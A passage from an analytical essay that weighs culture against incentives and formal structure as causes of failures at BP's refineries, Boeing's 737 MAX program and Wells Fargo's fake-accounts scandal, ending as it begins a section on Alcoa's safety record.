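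The panel also couldn't work out why some refineries remained short of money after BP began raising their budgets in 2002. The head of refining said he knew of no case in which BP had refused to pay to fix a known safety problem. Perhaps plant managers didn't see the problems, or asked for less because they thought their superiors wanted low costs. BP's chief executive, John Browne, told staff in 2006 that refining had developed a "make do" mentality in lean years, and that a business used to going without something stops noticing that it is missing. If Browne was right, structure would explain how the habit began, because budget cuts created it, but raising the budget would not be enough to end it.

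The restart of the Texas City refinery is some of the best evidence for the structural view. BP shut the whole refinery in September 2005 because of a hurricane and began reopening it in March 2006. It started no unit until engineers had inspected every piece of equipment and everyone working on the unit was confident that it was safe. It also promised to spend $1 billion there over five years. Within a few months, managers at all levels reported that workers had begun to believe safety came before production. But the refinery still scored below the five-refinery average on 62 of the 65 survey statements that May, and one senior manager thought the old culture would return within six months if the effort stopped. The deaths of 15 people may also have changed attitudes regardless of what BP did.

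### Reports without repairs

Hopkins describes workshops at Texas City that taught staff to report signs of danger but gave nobody the resources to respond. The workshops were part of an attempt to turn BP's refineries into "high reliability organizations", which run for long periods with very few errors. In terms of the trust game, managers didn't honor the trust that workers placed in them by reporting.

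Other BP programs had the same weakness. The panel found that head office kept sending the refineries new initiatives without extra money for them. Managers called these initiatives "unfunded mandates", and workers called them the "flavor of the month". The manager in charge of the high-reliability program for all of BP's refineries had a very small staff and described the job as being a "cheerleader".

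At Cherry Point, sixty hourly workers, contractors and managers met for a full day every month to deal with safety problems, and the refinery raised the group's budget from $500,000 to $750,000 because the committee was so popular. This suggests that people keep raising concerns when those concerns lead to action. But Cherry Point's leaders may have funded the committee because they already cared about what workers told them, in which case culture had shaped the structure.

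Some of the relief valves at Whiting, which let out gas before a vessel bursts, had thin metal seals called rupture disks beneath them. Pressure trapped between a disk and its valve can stop the system from working. In March 2006 the panel's consultants found this condition on a tower where operators had noted excess pressure at seven of eight disks in every quarterly log for two years, but no one had fixed it. Two months later, 87 percent of the Whiting employees surveyed said the culture encouraged raising concerns. They may well have been right, since encouraging people to raise concerns doesn't ensure that anyone will act on them.

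### Did the surveys predict anything?

The 2006 survey came after the incidents in the table, so it couldn't have predicted them. The explosion may also have lowered Texas City's scores by making employees judge their refinery more harshly.

BP did have earlier assessments. Consultants surveyed Texas City shortly before the explosion and reported in January 2005 that employees had a strong sense that a lack of resources contradicted the refinery's commitment to safety. But a consultant's June 2004 report on Toledo was at least as alarming, concluding that safety "as a value, does not exist in and throughout the leadership". Someone who read both reports before the explosion might easily have expected the next disaster at Toledo.

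Leaks were a clearer warning sign. Texas City's leaks of hazardous material from equipment rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. Toledo had 99 leaks in 2005, while none of the other three refineries had more than 17. The two refineries with the lowest survey scores also had the most leaks, although this depends on how honestly each refinery counted them.

The later history is harder to compare, because BP sold Texas City and Carson in 2013. In 2009, federal regulators proposed fining BP $87 million for failing to correct hazards at Texas City that it had agreed to correct after the explosion. BP contested the fine. The proposed fine is consistent with the refinery's low survey scores, but regulators were also watching Texas City especially closely.

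In September 2022, a fire killed two workers at the Toledo refinery, which BP still ran and co-owned. Flammable liquid had overflowed into a fuel gas system, and vapor ignited after workers drained some of the liquid onto the ground. Toledo's scores had been among the worst in the 2006 survey, but a refinery picked at random would have had a 40 percent chance of being one of the bottom two. The fire also came 16 years after the survey, and many of the workers surveyed had probably retired by then, since BP's refinery workforce was already aging in 2006.

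## Did the McDonnell Douglas merger change Boeing's culture or its incentives?

In August 1997 Boeing merged with McDonnell Douglas, a smaller American planemaker. In the popular account, engineers had run Boeing until then, and the merger brought in executives who cared more about profit. The account's best-known quotation comes from Harry Stonecipher, who had run McDonnell Douglas and became Boeing's president. He told the *Chicago Tribune* in 2004 that changing Boeing's culture had been the intent, "so it's run like a business rather than a great engineering firm". Two decades after the merger, two of Boeing's new 737 MAX jets crashed within five months, killing 346 people.

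This account contains three claims: that Boeing's old culture put engineering first, that the merger changed it, and that the change caused the crashes. Someone who holds the structural view could accept the history but say that the merger mattered because it changed what Boeing rewarded.

### Boeing before the merger

Most of the evidence about Boeing's old culture comes from people's recollections. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) reports that current and former employees remembered Boeing as an engineer's paradise where safety was always at the forefront. But these employees had contacted the committee after the crashes, so they were not a random sample, and they already knew about the crashes when they described the old culture. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report. Republican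 members did not endorse it, according to WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures*, and called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*.

An expert panel that Congress ordered after the crashes gives a more specific example in *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes* (2024), published by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American planemakers. When Boeing developed the 757 and 767, which entered service in the early 1980s, its specialists in human factors (how people use machines and make mistakes with them) worked closely with pilots and engineers in the Seattle area. The panel calls their work the gold standard of the time and cites a 1983 article on the subject, so this account doesn't rely only on fond memories.

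Boeing also built planes with fatal faults before the merger. Investigators concluded that a jammed rudder valve most likely caused 737 crashes in 1991 and 1994 that killed 157 people. The company wasn't in good commercial shape either. *Rough Landings* (Greenberg, Grunberg and colleagues, 2010), which is critical of the merger, describes the earlier Boeing as a "somewhat bloated, plodding firm" that had to change quickly to compete.

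### What employees said over ten years

The best evidence about what the merger did to Boeing's staff comes from the study behind *Turbulence*, the book from which *Rough Landings* is adapted. The researchers began in 1996, before the merger, so they didn't have to ask people to recall what Boeing used to be like. They continued until 2006. According to Cascade PBS's *Survivor's guilt at Boeing* (2009), they started with 3,500 employees, from assembly-line workers to senior managers.

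Surveys of Boeing employees found that satisfaction and commitment fell sharply and stress surged. Stonecipher had announced that Boeing would aim for double-digit profit margins, and in 1998 he warned employees to stop behaving like a family and become more like a team, whose members lose their places if they don't perform. Years later, employees still complained about losing the family feeling. In the 2006 survey, one manager wrote that since Stonecipher took over, "We lost our way, our moral compass, our business vision."

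This is good evidence that something important changed. But the researchers attribute the drop to the merger together with repeated layoffs, cultural changes and a focus on short-term profits. Workers who fear a layoff will be less satisfied under any culture. The researchers also had no similar company to compare with Boeing. When two of them spoke to Northwest Labor Press (2011), the interviewer suggested that the same changes in management were happening well beyond Boeing. If so, Boeing might have made some of them without the merger.

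Satisfaction is also a poor measure of safety culture. Morale recovered after Boeing launched the 787 Dreamliner in 2003, because staff were excited to be building a new plane. Yet Greenberg and colleagues say in *Rough Landings* that a "culture of fear, distrust and silence" on the same project stifled employees who had warned early on that Boeing was handing too much of the work to suppliers. They think this culture emerged around the time of the merger, and they support the claim with events and employees' comments instead of survey figures. But hindsight about the crashes can't have influenced them, because they published in December 2010, before Boeing decided to build the 737 MAX.

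### From a new engine to two crashes

The 737 sits low to the ground, so Boeing had to mount the MAX's larger engines farther forward and higher on the wings. This made the nose more likely to pitch up in some conditions. To counter that, Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on only one of the plane's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the wing meets the air.

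On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS more than 20 times on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the plane crashed into the sea. On March 10, 2019, the same kind of failure triggered MCAS four times on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed six minutes after takeoff.

Some of Boeing's decisions saved money in obvious ways. Boeing wanted airlines to be able to move pilots from the older 737 to the MAX without simulator training. Its chief technical pilot for the 737 talked one airline out of such training, and in December 2017 wrote to a colleague, "I save this company a sick amount of $$$$." Boeing also removed references to MCAS from the pilots' manual. It didn't tell the FAA that one of its own test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and had judged the result "catastrophic".

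Other decisions look more like ordinary engineering mistakes. One engineer wrongly assumed that MCAS would shut down if it received faulty data. Another raised concerns that it could activate repeatedly, but Boeing judged repeated activation to be no worse than a single one. A company that put engineering first might have caught these errors, but the rudder crashes suggest it might also have missed them.

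In November 2016, before the crashes, Boeing surveyed the employees it had authorized to certify planes on the FAA's behalf. Of those who responded, 39 percent had experienced "undue pressure" and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it, although 90 percent said they felt comfortable raising it with their managers. If everyone answered both questions, at least 19 percent were comfortable raising it but also worried about the consequences of reporting it. The committee's account includes no comparable survey from before the merger, so these figures can't show that the merger created the pressure.

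### Rival explanations and their dates

Several other changes could have led to the same decisions.

| Change | When it happened | Connection with the merger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Boeing employees certify planes for the FAA | For decades before 1997, with a broader program from 2005 | The FAA's decision |
| Boeing buys parts from other companies | Engines before 1997, many more parts afterwards | Probably sped up by the new leaders |
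| Headquarters leaves Seattle for Chicago | 2001 | Four years later, under the merged company |
| Airbus offers the A320neo | December 2010 | None |
| Boeing spends $60.5 billion on dividends and share buybacks | 2013–2019 | Fits the new leaders' priorities, but began 16 years after the merger |

Competition from Airbus has the clearest link to the MAX. The A320neo was an existing plane with new engines that promised up to 15 percent better fuel efficiency. In January 2011 the head of Boeing's airliner business told employees that Boeing probably wouldn't put new engines on the 737 and would design a new small plane instead. That spring American Airlines, which had bought only Boeing planes for more than a decade, told Boeing it was about to order hundreds of Airbus jets. Boeing reversed its position and by the end of August had launched the MAX with commitments for 496 planes.

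One analyst estimated that new engines would cost about $3 billion and a new plane about $10 billion. The new engines would be ready sooner, too. An engineering-minded company might well have made the same choice, since it too could have lost one of its best customers. But while the A320neo explains why Boeing was in a hurry, it doesn't explain why Boeing kept the test pilot's result from the FAA.

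Delegated certification helps explain why nobody outside Boeing stopped the MAX's design. The FAA doesn't have enough staff to check everything on a new plane, so it authorizes some of the manufacturer's employees to do part of the work. In 2013 it had delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification tasks to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before it approved the plane, it had delegated 79 of 91.

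The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that some of these employees raised problems inside Boeing but didn't tell the FAA, because no rule required them to. Since they did speak up internally, a culture of silence can't be the whole explanation. The lack of a reporting requirement was a gap in the formal structure, although a more determined employee might have called the FAA anyway.

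Other companies had this arrangement too. In 2018 four American planemakers together approved about 94 percent of the certification activities for their own aircraft. Comparing their records might show whether Boeing's culture made delegation more dangerous there than elsewhere, but the committee investigated only Boeing's program.

The FAA had similar problems without going through a merger. In a survey of its aviation safety staff in late 2019, 49 percent didn't expect the agency to address safety concerns. In the branch that certifies aircraft, 56 percent thought outside influence on the agency was affecting safety. The survey followed the crashes, which may have made staff more critical. Still, the results suggest that commercial pressure and heavy delegation can damage safety culture without a merger.

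The financial evidence is less specific. The economist William Lazonick argues that dividends and buybacks may have left Boeing with too little to spend on testing and safety analysis. Boeing could have afforded more of both, but that doesn't show that it dropped a particular test to pay for buybacks. If executives' pay depended on the share price, that incentive could explain the payouts without a change of culture.

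Penalties from the regulator were small. In 2015 Boeing paid $12 million to settle a series of FAA enforcement cases, about the profit on one MAX, which the credit-rating agency Moody's later estimated at $12 million to $15 million. The MAX crashes had cost Boeing nearly $19 billion by January 2020, so the company as a whole had a strong financial reason to avoid them. A manager who had to meet that year's schedule had much less reason, because a crash was unlikely and might not happen until the manager had left the job.

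Outsourcing and the headquarters move probably mattered less to the MAX. Northwest Labor Press reports that outsourcing went furthest on the 787, where suppliers took on development, investment and risk. Boeing had lost more than $26 billion producing that plane by January 2015, so outsourcing wasn't even good for profits. The expert panel lists the headquarters move among the decisions that eroded Boeing's human factors work, along with downsizing, decentralization and reorganization. Executives' decisions could plausibly have affected MCAS this way, since its designers misjudged how quickly pilots would react. But a loss of specialists is a change in structure, even if executives allowed it because of their beliefs.

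### Is Airbus a fair comparison?

Airbus sold similar planes to the same airlines and also chose to put new engines on an old design. It didn't merge with McDonnell Douglas, and the A320neo has had nothing like the MCAS crashes. This comparison alone doesn't show that the difference was cultural.

However, Airbus had an easier engineering problem than Boeing. The A320 stands higher off the ground than the 737 and is about twenty years newer, so larger engines fit under its wings with less rearrangement. Airbus also launched its plane first, so it didn't have to catch up with a rival. It has a different home regulator, and European governments own part of it. With so many differences between only two companies, the comparison can't isolate the effect of culture. It is useful mainly as evidence against the claim that competition alone makes such crashes inevitable.

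### What one merger can show

The first two claims in the popular account are partly right. Boeing had real strengths in engineering before 1997, and afterwards its leaders openly put more weight on profit, which its employees noticed and disliked. The third claim, that this change led to the MAX crashes, is much weaker. The crashes came more than twenty years later, after a new rival plane, a new delegation program and further changes of leadership. Jim McNerney, who was chief executive when Boeing launched the MAX, had come from 3M, not McDonnell Douglas.

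We also can't use the merger to separate the effects of culture from those of incentives, because the same people changed both. Stonecipher brought a belief about what a company is for and turned it into profit targets. Boeing's history alone fits two explanations. Those targets may have led to the decisions about the MAX, in which case culture harmed safety by shaping incentives. Engineers may also have stopped raising doubts because they no longer expected support, in which case culture had a further effect of its own.

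A study of Boeing modeled on the one of merging financial advisory firms would compare sites or teams that had the same targets but received different numbers of managers from McDonnell Douglas. It would use records of how they handled safety problems before and after 1997. It might find little, because influence in the advisory firms ran mainly from the larger group to the smaller one, whereas in the popular account of Boeing the smaller company changed the larger. Such a change is more likely to have come through executives' power over budgets and promotions than through colleagues picking up each other's habits.

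### Four missing bolts

On January 5, 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of a 737 MAX 9 soon after an Alaska Airlines flight left Portland, Oregon. Eight people had minor injuries. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025), the plug came off because four bolts that should have held it in place were already missing when Boeing delivered the plane.

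Spirit AeroSystems, a supplier, had delivered the fuselage with five faulty rivets near the plug. In September 2023, Boeing workers at the factory in Renton, Washington, removed the bolts and opened the plug so that Spirit's mechanics could reach the rivets. Boeing's procedures required a record of the removal, which would have triggered an inspection after the plug was closed, but nobody created one. Investigators never learned who opened the plug, and none of the staff experienced with the task were on duty at the time.

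As at the Davis-Besse reactor, a written rule would have prevented the failure if people had followed it. But the NTSB found that the rule was hard to use, that training on it was poor, and that Boeing had known about compliance problems for at least ten years. It concluded that the probable cause was Boeing's failure to provide adequate training, guidance and oversight. It also criticized how Boeing handled a decline in workers' experience. The expert panel also reports that many experienced engineering and manufacturing staff left or retired during the pandemic.

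These faults are mostly structural and more recent than the merger. Culture may help explain why Boeing tolerated a widely ignored rule for a decade, but that habit need not date from the 1997 merger. A confusing procedure and a production schedule could have created it in any year.

### Reforms since 2019

After the MAX crashes, Boeing made the kinds of changes that Andrew Hopkins recommends. In 2019 its board set up a permanent safety committee, and the company decided that all its engineers would report up to the chief engineer instead of to the managers of its businesses. It also opened Speak Up, an internal portal for confidential reports. In 2020 the board gave itself the power to take back bonuses from executives whose misconduct or negligence compromised safety. By 2022 Boeing had separated the employees who certify planes for the FAA from the design teams and appointed an ombudsperson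 to advise them.

The expert panel worked from March 2023 to February 2024 and conducted more than 250 interviews. It found a "disconnect" between senior managers and the rest of the company over safety culture. Many employees didn't know about Boeing's safety culture program, and others doubted that it would last. Employees doubted that Speak Up, the company's reporting system, was anonymous and preferred to report problems to their own managers, but the panel couldn't confirm that anyone tracked those reports. Boeing had the slogan "Seek, Speak & Listen", but the panel saw little attention to seeking or listening.

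Four years of reorganization hadn't won employees' trust, which could mean that culture lags behind structure. But the reorganization was also incomplete. An unwelcome decision could still hurt the pay or furlough ranking of employees who certified planes. Some managers could investigate safety reports from their own part of the company while also deciding the pay and promotion of the people involved. Product safety accounted for only about 4 percent of executives' annual bonus for 2022, compared with 10 percent for safety in BP's Texas City bonus plan. Employees may therefore have doubted the reforms because they understood their incentives. The panel also had no matching interviews from before 2019, so it couldn't measure how much had improved.

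The FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, according to the FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024). A company survey reported the following spring found that the share of employees proud to work at Boeing had fallen from 91 percent to 67 percent, according to AirlineGeeks' *Boeing Tries Culture Shift After Worker Survey Shows Morale Issues* (2025). Airways adds that only 42 percent had confidence in senior leaders, although most thought their direct managers were effective. That fits the panel's finding that people preferred to report problems to their own manager. But the decline in pride followed strikes and bad publicity as well as safety failures.

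OPB (2025) reported that in June 2025 the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, credited Kelly Ortberg, who had become Boeing's chief executive the previous summer, with many safety improvements but wanted more. The FAA told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that it had "fundamentally changed" its oversight of Boeing since the door-plug accident. Because the new chief executive and stricter oversight arrived within a year of each other, the cause of any later improvement will be as hard to identify as the cause of the decline was. The NTSB found that Boeing needs accurate and continuing data about its safety culture, and it encouraged the FAA to assess that culture too. Both would help identify the cause of any improvement.

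## Was the Wells Fargo scandal caused by culture or by sales incentives?

Employees of Wells Fargo, one of the largest US banks, opened accounts that customers hadn't asked for. The bank had both demanding sales quotas and a strong sales culture. The harm was fraud rather than injury, but the causal question is the same as it is for safety. Because Wells Fargo sold the same products through thousands of branches, we can compare its regions with each other and the bank with its rivals.

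The bank's strategy was cross-selling, or selling more products to existing customers. The Los Angeles Times (2013) reported that staff had to sell at least four products to 80 percent of their customers, and that executives urged them to reach the "Great 8", an average of eight products per household. *The Wells Fargo Cross-Selling Scandal* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2019) reports that if a branch missed its daily target, the bank added the shortfall to the next day's target.

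The bank later admitted in the Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* that employees had met these targets by forging signatures and creating PINs for debit cards that nobody had requested. In "simulated funding", they moved a customer's money into a new account to make it look as if the customer was using it. Some entered false phone numbers so that the bank couldn't survey the customer.

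When regulators fined Wells Fargo $185 million in September 2016, the estimate was about 2.1 million potentially unauthorized accounts. The bank raised it to 3.5 million in August 2017, because better methods raised the count for the original period to 2.55 million and a longer period added 981,000. These are counts of suspicious accounts, some of which customers may have wanted. The bank dismissed about 5,300 employees between January 2011 and March 2016, almost all from branches, and in 2020 it paid $3 billion to settle federal investigations.

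### Blaming individuals

After the first newspaper reports in 2013, a Wells Fargo spokesman blamed "a breakdown in a small number of our team members". The chief executive, John Stumpf, agreed, reasoning that because the bank dismissed about 1 percent of its retail staff each year for sales violations, the other 99 percent were behaving properly. The bank's auditors reviewed the design of the pay plans and concluded that it did not promote unethical behavior.

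Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), which the bank's independent directors commissioned after the scandal, describes an August 2004 memo by an internal investigator on "gaming", the bank's word for faking sales. Cases had risen from 63 in 2000 to a projected 680 in 2004. The investigator attributed the cheating to employees' fear of losing their jobs, and recommended that the bank consider reducing or dropping sales goals. Two other banks had dismissed far fewer people for such offenses after they changed their incentives.

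Wells Fargo dismissed about a thousand people a year, which should have reduced the misconduct if a few dishonest employees had been the problem, but allegations kept rising until late 2013. Staff turnover in the retail bank was at least 30 percent a year from 2011 to 2015. At that rate, only about 17 percent of employees would remain after five years. The misconduct must therefore have depended on something that outlasted most branch employees, such as the quotas, the managers or habits that newcomers learned.

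The independent directors blamed both culture and structure. They found that a distorted sales culture and performance-management system, combined with aggressive managers, had pressured employees to cheat, and that the bank's decentralized structure had given Carrie Tolstedt, the head of the retail bank, too much autonomy. Her unit's risk officer reported to her, much as the process safety manager at Texas City reported to a manager with other priorities. When a regional executive discussed sales pressure with the bank's chief risk officer in 2012, Tolstedt told the executive to stop talking to him.

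*One Take on the Report of the Independent Directors of Wells Fargo* (2017), a commentary on the same Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, called such reports only nominally independent. The four directors who oversaw the Wells Fargo report faced a shareholder vote on their own jobs two weeks after its release. Tolstedt, whom they blamed heavily, declined to be interviewed. But prosecutors reached a similar conclusion about sales goals and pressure, and the bank accepted it.

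### Regions and their managers

Misconduct varied by region. Through 2013, California and Arizona had far more suspected simulated funding per employee than other states. The Wells Fargo directors found that managers in both states were known for putting extreme pressure on their subordinates, and that some phoned them several times a day about sales.

Pam Conboy took over Arizona in 2007, and within two years the region went from last to first in the bank's sales rankings. Witnesses said that she or some of her subordinates encouraged staff to sell customers duplicate accounts regardless of need. Tolstedt held Conboy up as a model and sent other regional leaders to study her methods, though many regions didn't copy them.

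Shelley Freeman ran Wells Fargo's Los Angeles region until 2009 and then its Florida region until 2013, and account quality was low in both while she ran them. The best available measure of quality is the funding rate, the share of new accounts into which customers put more than a trivial amount of money. The rate in Los Angeles was below the bank's average until 2009 and above it afterwards. In September 2012 Florida's rate was about 71 percent, compared with 77 percent for the whole retail bank.

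This looks like an effect of local management under one company's rules, but the regions didn't have equal quotas. The West Coast had a history of fast sales growth that senior executives were determined to continue, so its managers may have pressed harder to meet higher expectations. Florida's branches came from Wachovia, another bank, and their staff were still new to the system. Los Angeles and neighboring Orange County also had the most suspected simulated funding per employee of any region between 2011 and 2015, after Freeman left.

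Bad practices also spread at Wells Fargo when employees moved, just as they did between financial advisory firms that merged. One East Coast branch manager had learned on the West Coast to present debit cards as if they came automatically with an account.

### When the targets rose

The January sales campaign is a better test of the quotas because the branches and most of their staff were the same as in other months. From 2003 to 2012 the bank set higher daily targets in January. In every year from 2008 on, the funding rate for accounts opened in January was below the monthly average. A branch's culture is unlikely to get worse each January and then recover. Customers may have less money to deposit after Christmas, though, and the campaign also brought more rallies and rankings, so the quota wasn't the only thing that changed.

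Over the longer term, misconduct rose as the targets became harder to meet and fell after the bank began to lower them in 2013.

| Measure | Second quarter of 2007 | Fourth quarter of 2013 | First quarter of 2016 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Allegations of sales misconduct | 288 | 1,469 | 958 |
| Resulting dismissals and resignations | 61 | 447 | 162 |

The funding rate similarly fell from about 90 percent in 2005 to below 80 percent in 2012, then rose above 95 percent by 2016.

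The bank's sales targets could have caused the rise in fake sales even if nobody's values had changed, because each year's target built on the previous year's sales, including the fake ones. Suppose a branch sells 100 products a month, of which customers want 95. If the target grows 8 percent a year and demand grows 2 percent, then after three years the branch has to sell 126 products a month, but customers want only about 101. If it meets that target, unwanted products will have grown from 5 percent of its sales to 20 percent.

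The fall after 2013 is harder to interpret. The newspaper articles and closer monitoring may have deterred people as much as the lower targets did. The bank also paused its proactive monitoring in late 2013 and early 2014, partly because executives worried about how many people it was dismissing. Separate figures given to the board show 960 dismissals in 2015 and 483 in the first five months of 2016, a higher monthly rate, so the improvement may have stalled.

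### Pay or fear?

The bonuses were small. In early 2012, a banker who made about nine qualifying sales a day could earn $250 for the quarter, and one who made 13 could earn $800. The difference is roughly $2 for each additional sale.

Lawyers for the directors read the records of 1,341 investigations that had ended in dismissal or resignation. Employees often said sales pressure had driven them to cheat, but they seldom mentioned bonuses. They may have thought pressure was a more forgivable excuse than wanting money, and the lawyers didn't choose the records at random. Still, the bonuses were small, which makes the employees' account believable.

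Employees' fear of losing their jobs over missed sales goals was partly justified. After 2010 the bank tied performance ratings to sales, and witnesses said it sometimes dismissed people who missed their goals. But the directors couldn't establish how many people had lost their jobs this way. Executives called some of their plans "50/50" because they expected only half the regions to meet them, so missing a target can't have led automatically to dismissal.

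The quota and the rating system are formal structure, while the belief that missing a quota was unforgivable is culture. Employees often said their branch managers had told them to cheat or given them improper guidance, but the pressure could also be implicit. One branch employee said everyone knew what a manager meant by remarking late in the day that the branch still needed a certain number of accounts. At another branch, the same remark could have meant "make a few more calls."

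Ranking employees against each other probably made these expectations matter more. If nobody at a branch cheats, a low sales total may just mean that the neighborhood has few customers, but if half the staff cheat, the honest employees look lazy. Two branches with the same quota could therefore settle into different habits, as in the economic models of culture.

Attempts to change behavior while keeping the quotas had limited success. The bank began ethics training for its sales staff in 2002, but cases kept increasing. Freeman's successor in Los Angeles, John Sotoodeh, gave awards that took customer service into account and expanded ethics training. During his tenure, the region's funding rate was better than the bank's, even after analysts removed suspected simulated funding, but the region still became the center of simulated funding. Sotoodeh also had a reputation for applying pressure,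 so his tenure wasn't a pure test of a better culture.

The fraud probably wouldn't have reached this scale without sales quotas, since employees gain little from opening fake accounts if nobody tracks how many they open. Local expectations probably affected how many employees responded to the quotas by cheating. The evidence is too confounded to determine how much of the misconduct was due to quotas and how much to local expectations.

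### Why executives kept the quotas

The fake accounts earned the bank very little. It refunded about $6 million in fees, and unused accounts cost it money to maintain. A belief shared among executives shaped the bank's sales incentives. Tolstedt and her staff kept the quotas because they believed that aggressive selling also produced good accounts. Her head of planning thought it acceptable to sell ten low-quality accounts to get one good one.

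That belief went back to Norwest, which had a program to promote cross-selling before it merged with Wells Fargo in 1998. Norwest's leaders brought the program to the merged bank. But executives also had incentives to keep believing in cross-selling, because the bank promoted its cross-selling figures to investors and the growth of those figures affected some executives' pay, including Tolstedt's.

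The bank promised in its published values to start with what the customer needed, but that didn't prevent any of this. Favorable employee and customer surveys reassured Stumpf about Tolstedt's leadership, but some of the customer surveys were unreliable because staff had tampered with them. At least 192 customers' phone numbers were deleted as a result of one branch manager's scheme to avoid poor scores.

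### Did other banks have the same problem?

After the scandal, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks, reviewed sales practices at more than 40 large and midsize banks. Its head, Joseph Otting, told the Senate that the agency had examined 500 million to 600 million accounts opened over three years and found about 10,000 unauthorized ones, according to American Banker's *Banks took wide-ranging actions to head off more sales abuses*. That is about one in 55,000. Otting said the problem was not systemic across the industry.

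Some of these banks had incentives similar to Wells Fargo's. According to the Los Angeles Times (2018), Otting wrote to lawmakers that some gave employees credit for accounts that customers never used or that were funded with transfers from the same bank. Wells Fargo had done both. If similar incentives led to far less fraud at other banks, incentives can't fully explain the scandal.

But the review didn't establish that these banks set equally demanding quotas or punished people equally for missing them. A target gives employees a reason to fake sales only if it exceeds what customers want, but even a small excess can give them that reason every day. Wells Fargo may have differed mainly in how far its targets exceeded demand.

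The totals aren't directly comparable either. Wells Fargo's 3.5 million accounts were potentially unauthorized, while the OCC's 10,000 were ones it had judged unauthorized. American Banker's *Credit cards draw regulators’ focus in review of unauthorized accounts* reports that some of the other banks couldn't prove employees had always opened accounts with customers' consent. Examiners may therefore have missed some cases. Reports of Otting's House testimony also differ. According to Reg Report's *Otting* (2018), he said that fewer than 20 percent of some 20,000 questionable accounts were unauthorized, which would be fewer than 4,000.

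The OCC never published its full findings, and because it had supervised Wells Fargo during the scandal, it had some interest in finding that the problem was unusual. It did issue 252 notices telling banks to correct weaknesses. Even so, differences in counting probably can't fully explain a gap between thousands and millions.

### After the quotas

Wells Fargo ended product sales goals in its branches on October 1, 2016, and in January 2017 it introduced a pay plan based on customer service, with a larger share of fixed pay. The directors' data on misconduct end in early 2016, so they don't cover the period after these changes. A fall in fake accounts would be weak evidence about culture, because employees no longer got credit for opening them.

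Misconduct under other incentives would better show whether culture played a role. Wells Fargo may also have harmed up to 800,000 customers by buying car insurance policies on their behalf between 2012 and 2017, an issue discussed at a U.S. Senate hearing in October 2017. Many had paid for coverage they didn't need. Branch quotas don't obviously explain this. It could have come from a wider disregard for customers, or from the same weak central controls that had failed to stop the fake accounts.

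Regulators focused on the bank's controls. The OCC ordered Wells Fargo to create a company-wide program to detect and prevent improper sales, and to hire an independent consultant to review its governance, according to the Treasury Department's inspector general (Treasury OIG, 2021). In 2018 the Federal Reserve barred the bank from growing beyond its end-of-2017 size, about $1.95 trillion in assets, until it improved its governance and risk management. The Fed also required the bank to replace three board members, according to ICBA's *Fed lifts growth restriction on Wells Fargo* (2025).

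These remedies worked mainly on structure. The cap was also a strong incentive because, unlike with a one-time fine, the bank kept losing business until regulators were satisfied. The Federal Reserve (2025) removed the cap on June 3, 2025, after an outside review of the improvements. The Federal Reserve (2026) ended the rest of the order in March 2026, after the bank showed that its new governance and risk program was effective.

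That is good evidence that the bank's controls improved, but it isn't direct evidence of what branch employees expect to happen if they miss a target or report a problem. In *Statement on Wells Fargo Asset Cap Termination by Governor Michael S. Barr* (2025), the Federal Reserve governor credited focused management, strong board oversight and strict supervision, and said that all three would have to continue. He apparently didn't expect the bank's new habits to last without outside pressure.

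The asset cap lasted seven years because the bank took years to satisfy regulators about its controls. Part of that work was moving more than 5,000 risk employees from the business units into a central organization. The bank had dropped its sales goals within a month of the 2016 settlement, so the length of the cap doesn't show that its culture was slow to change.

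## Can leaders improve safety by changing culture?

Paul O'Neill became chief executive of the American aluminum company Alcoa in 1987 and told its managers that nobody should ever get hurt at work. He also changed reporting lines, audits and penalties, and injuries fell steeply during his 13 years there. People often cite Alcoa as proof that a leader can make a company safer by changing its culture, but other evidence is needed to tell whether changing the culture alone would have worked.

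### Alcoa's injury rate

Alcoa's lost-workday rate is the number of injuries that keep someone off work for at least a day, per 200,000 hours worked (about what 100 people work in a year). ISHN's *Treasury chief gets blunt about safety* (2001), a trade magazine's account of a speech by O'Neill, gives a rate of 1.86 in 1987 and 0.14 in February 2001, just after he left. EHS Today's *NSC 2013* (2013) puts the final rate at 0.23. The rate therefore fell by 92 or 88 percent, depending on which final figure is used.

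The national figures in the table come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Rate of occupational injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers*, Ruser's *The changing composition of lost-workday injuries* (1999), and ISHN's *Injury rates reach another record low*.

| Cases per 100 workers a year | 1987 | Around 2000 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alcoa, days away from work | 1.86 | 0.14 (February 2001) | −92% |
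| US private industry, days away from work | 3.4 | 1.8 (2000) | −47% |
| US manufacturing, days away from work | 4.2 | 2.2 (1999) | −48% |
| US manufacturing, restricted work only | 1.0 | 2.4 (1999) | +140% |

Alcoa started well ahead of other companies and still improved much faster. Alcoa (2003) reported in a press release that its rate had fallen 85 percent since 1992, to 0.121, which implies a 1992 rate of about 0.8. Alcoa had therefore more than halved its rate in O'Neill's first five years, while the national rate fell only from 3.4 to 3.0.

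Other safety-conscious companies later improved about as quickly as Alcoa had. The Conference Board (2003), a business research group, surveyed leading US companies and found that their lost-time cases fell by more than 40 percent on average between 1999 and 2002. That is about 16 percent a year, compared with Alcoa's average of 17 percent under O'Neill. Alcoa was unusual in keeping up this pace for more than a decade.

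### What O'Neill changed

Alcoa had already tried to improve safety mostly by persuasion. Bill O'Rourke, a former Alcoa vice president in charge of safety, told the Carnegie Council (2012) that the company hired its first head of safety in the 1970s, then issued a policy signed by its top 12 officers, then trained everyone. Safety didn't improve much after any of these steps.

O'Neill's measures were different, as the table shows.

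| Measure | Type |
| --- | --- |
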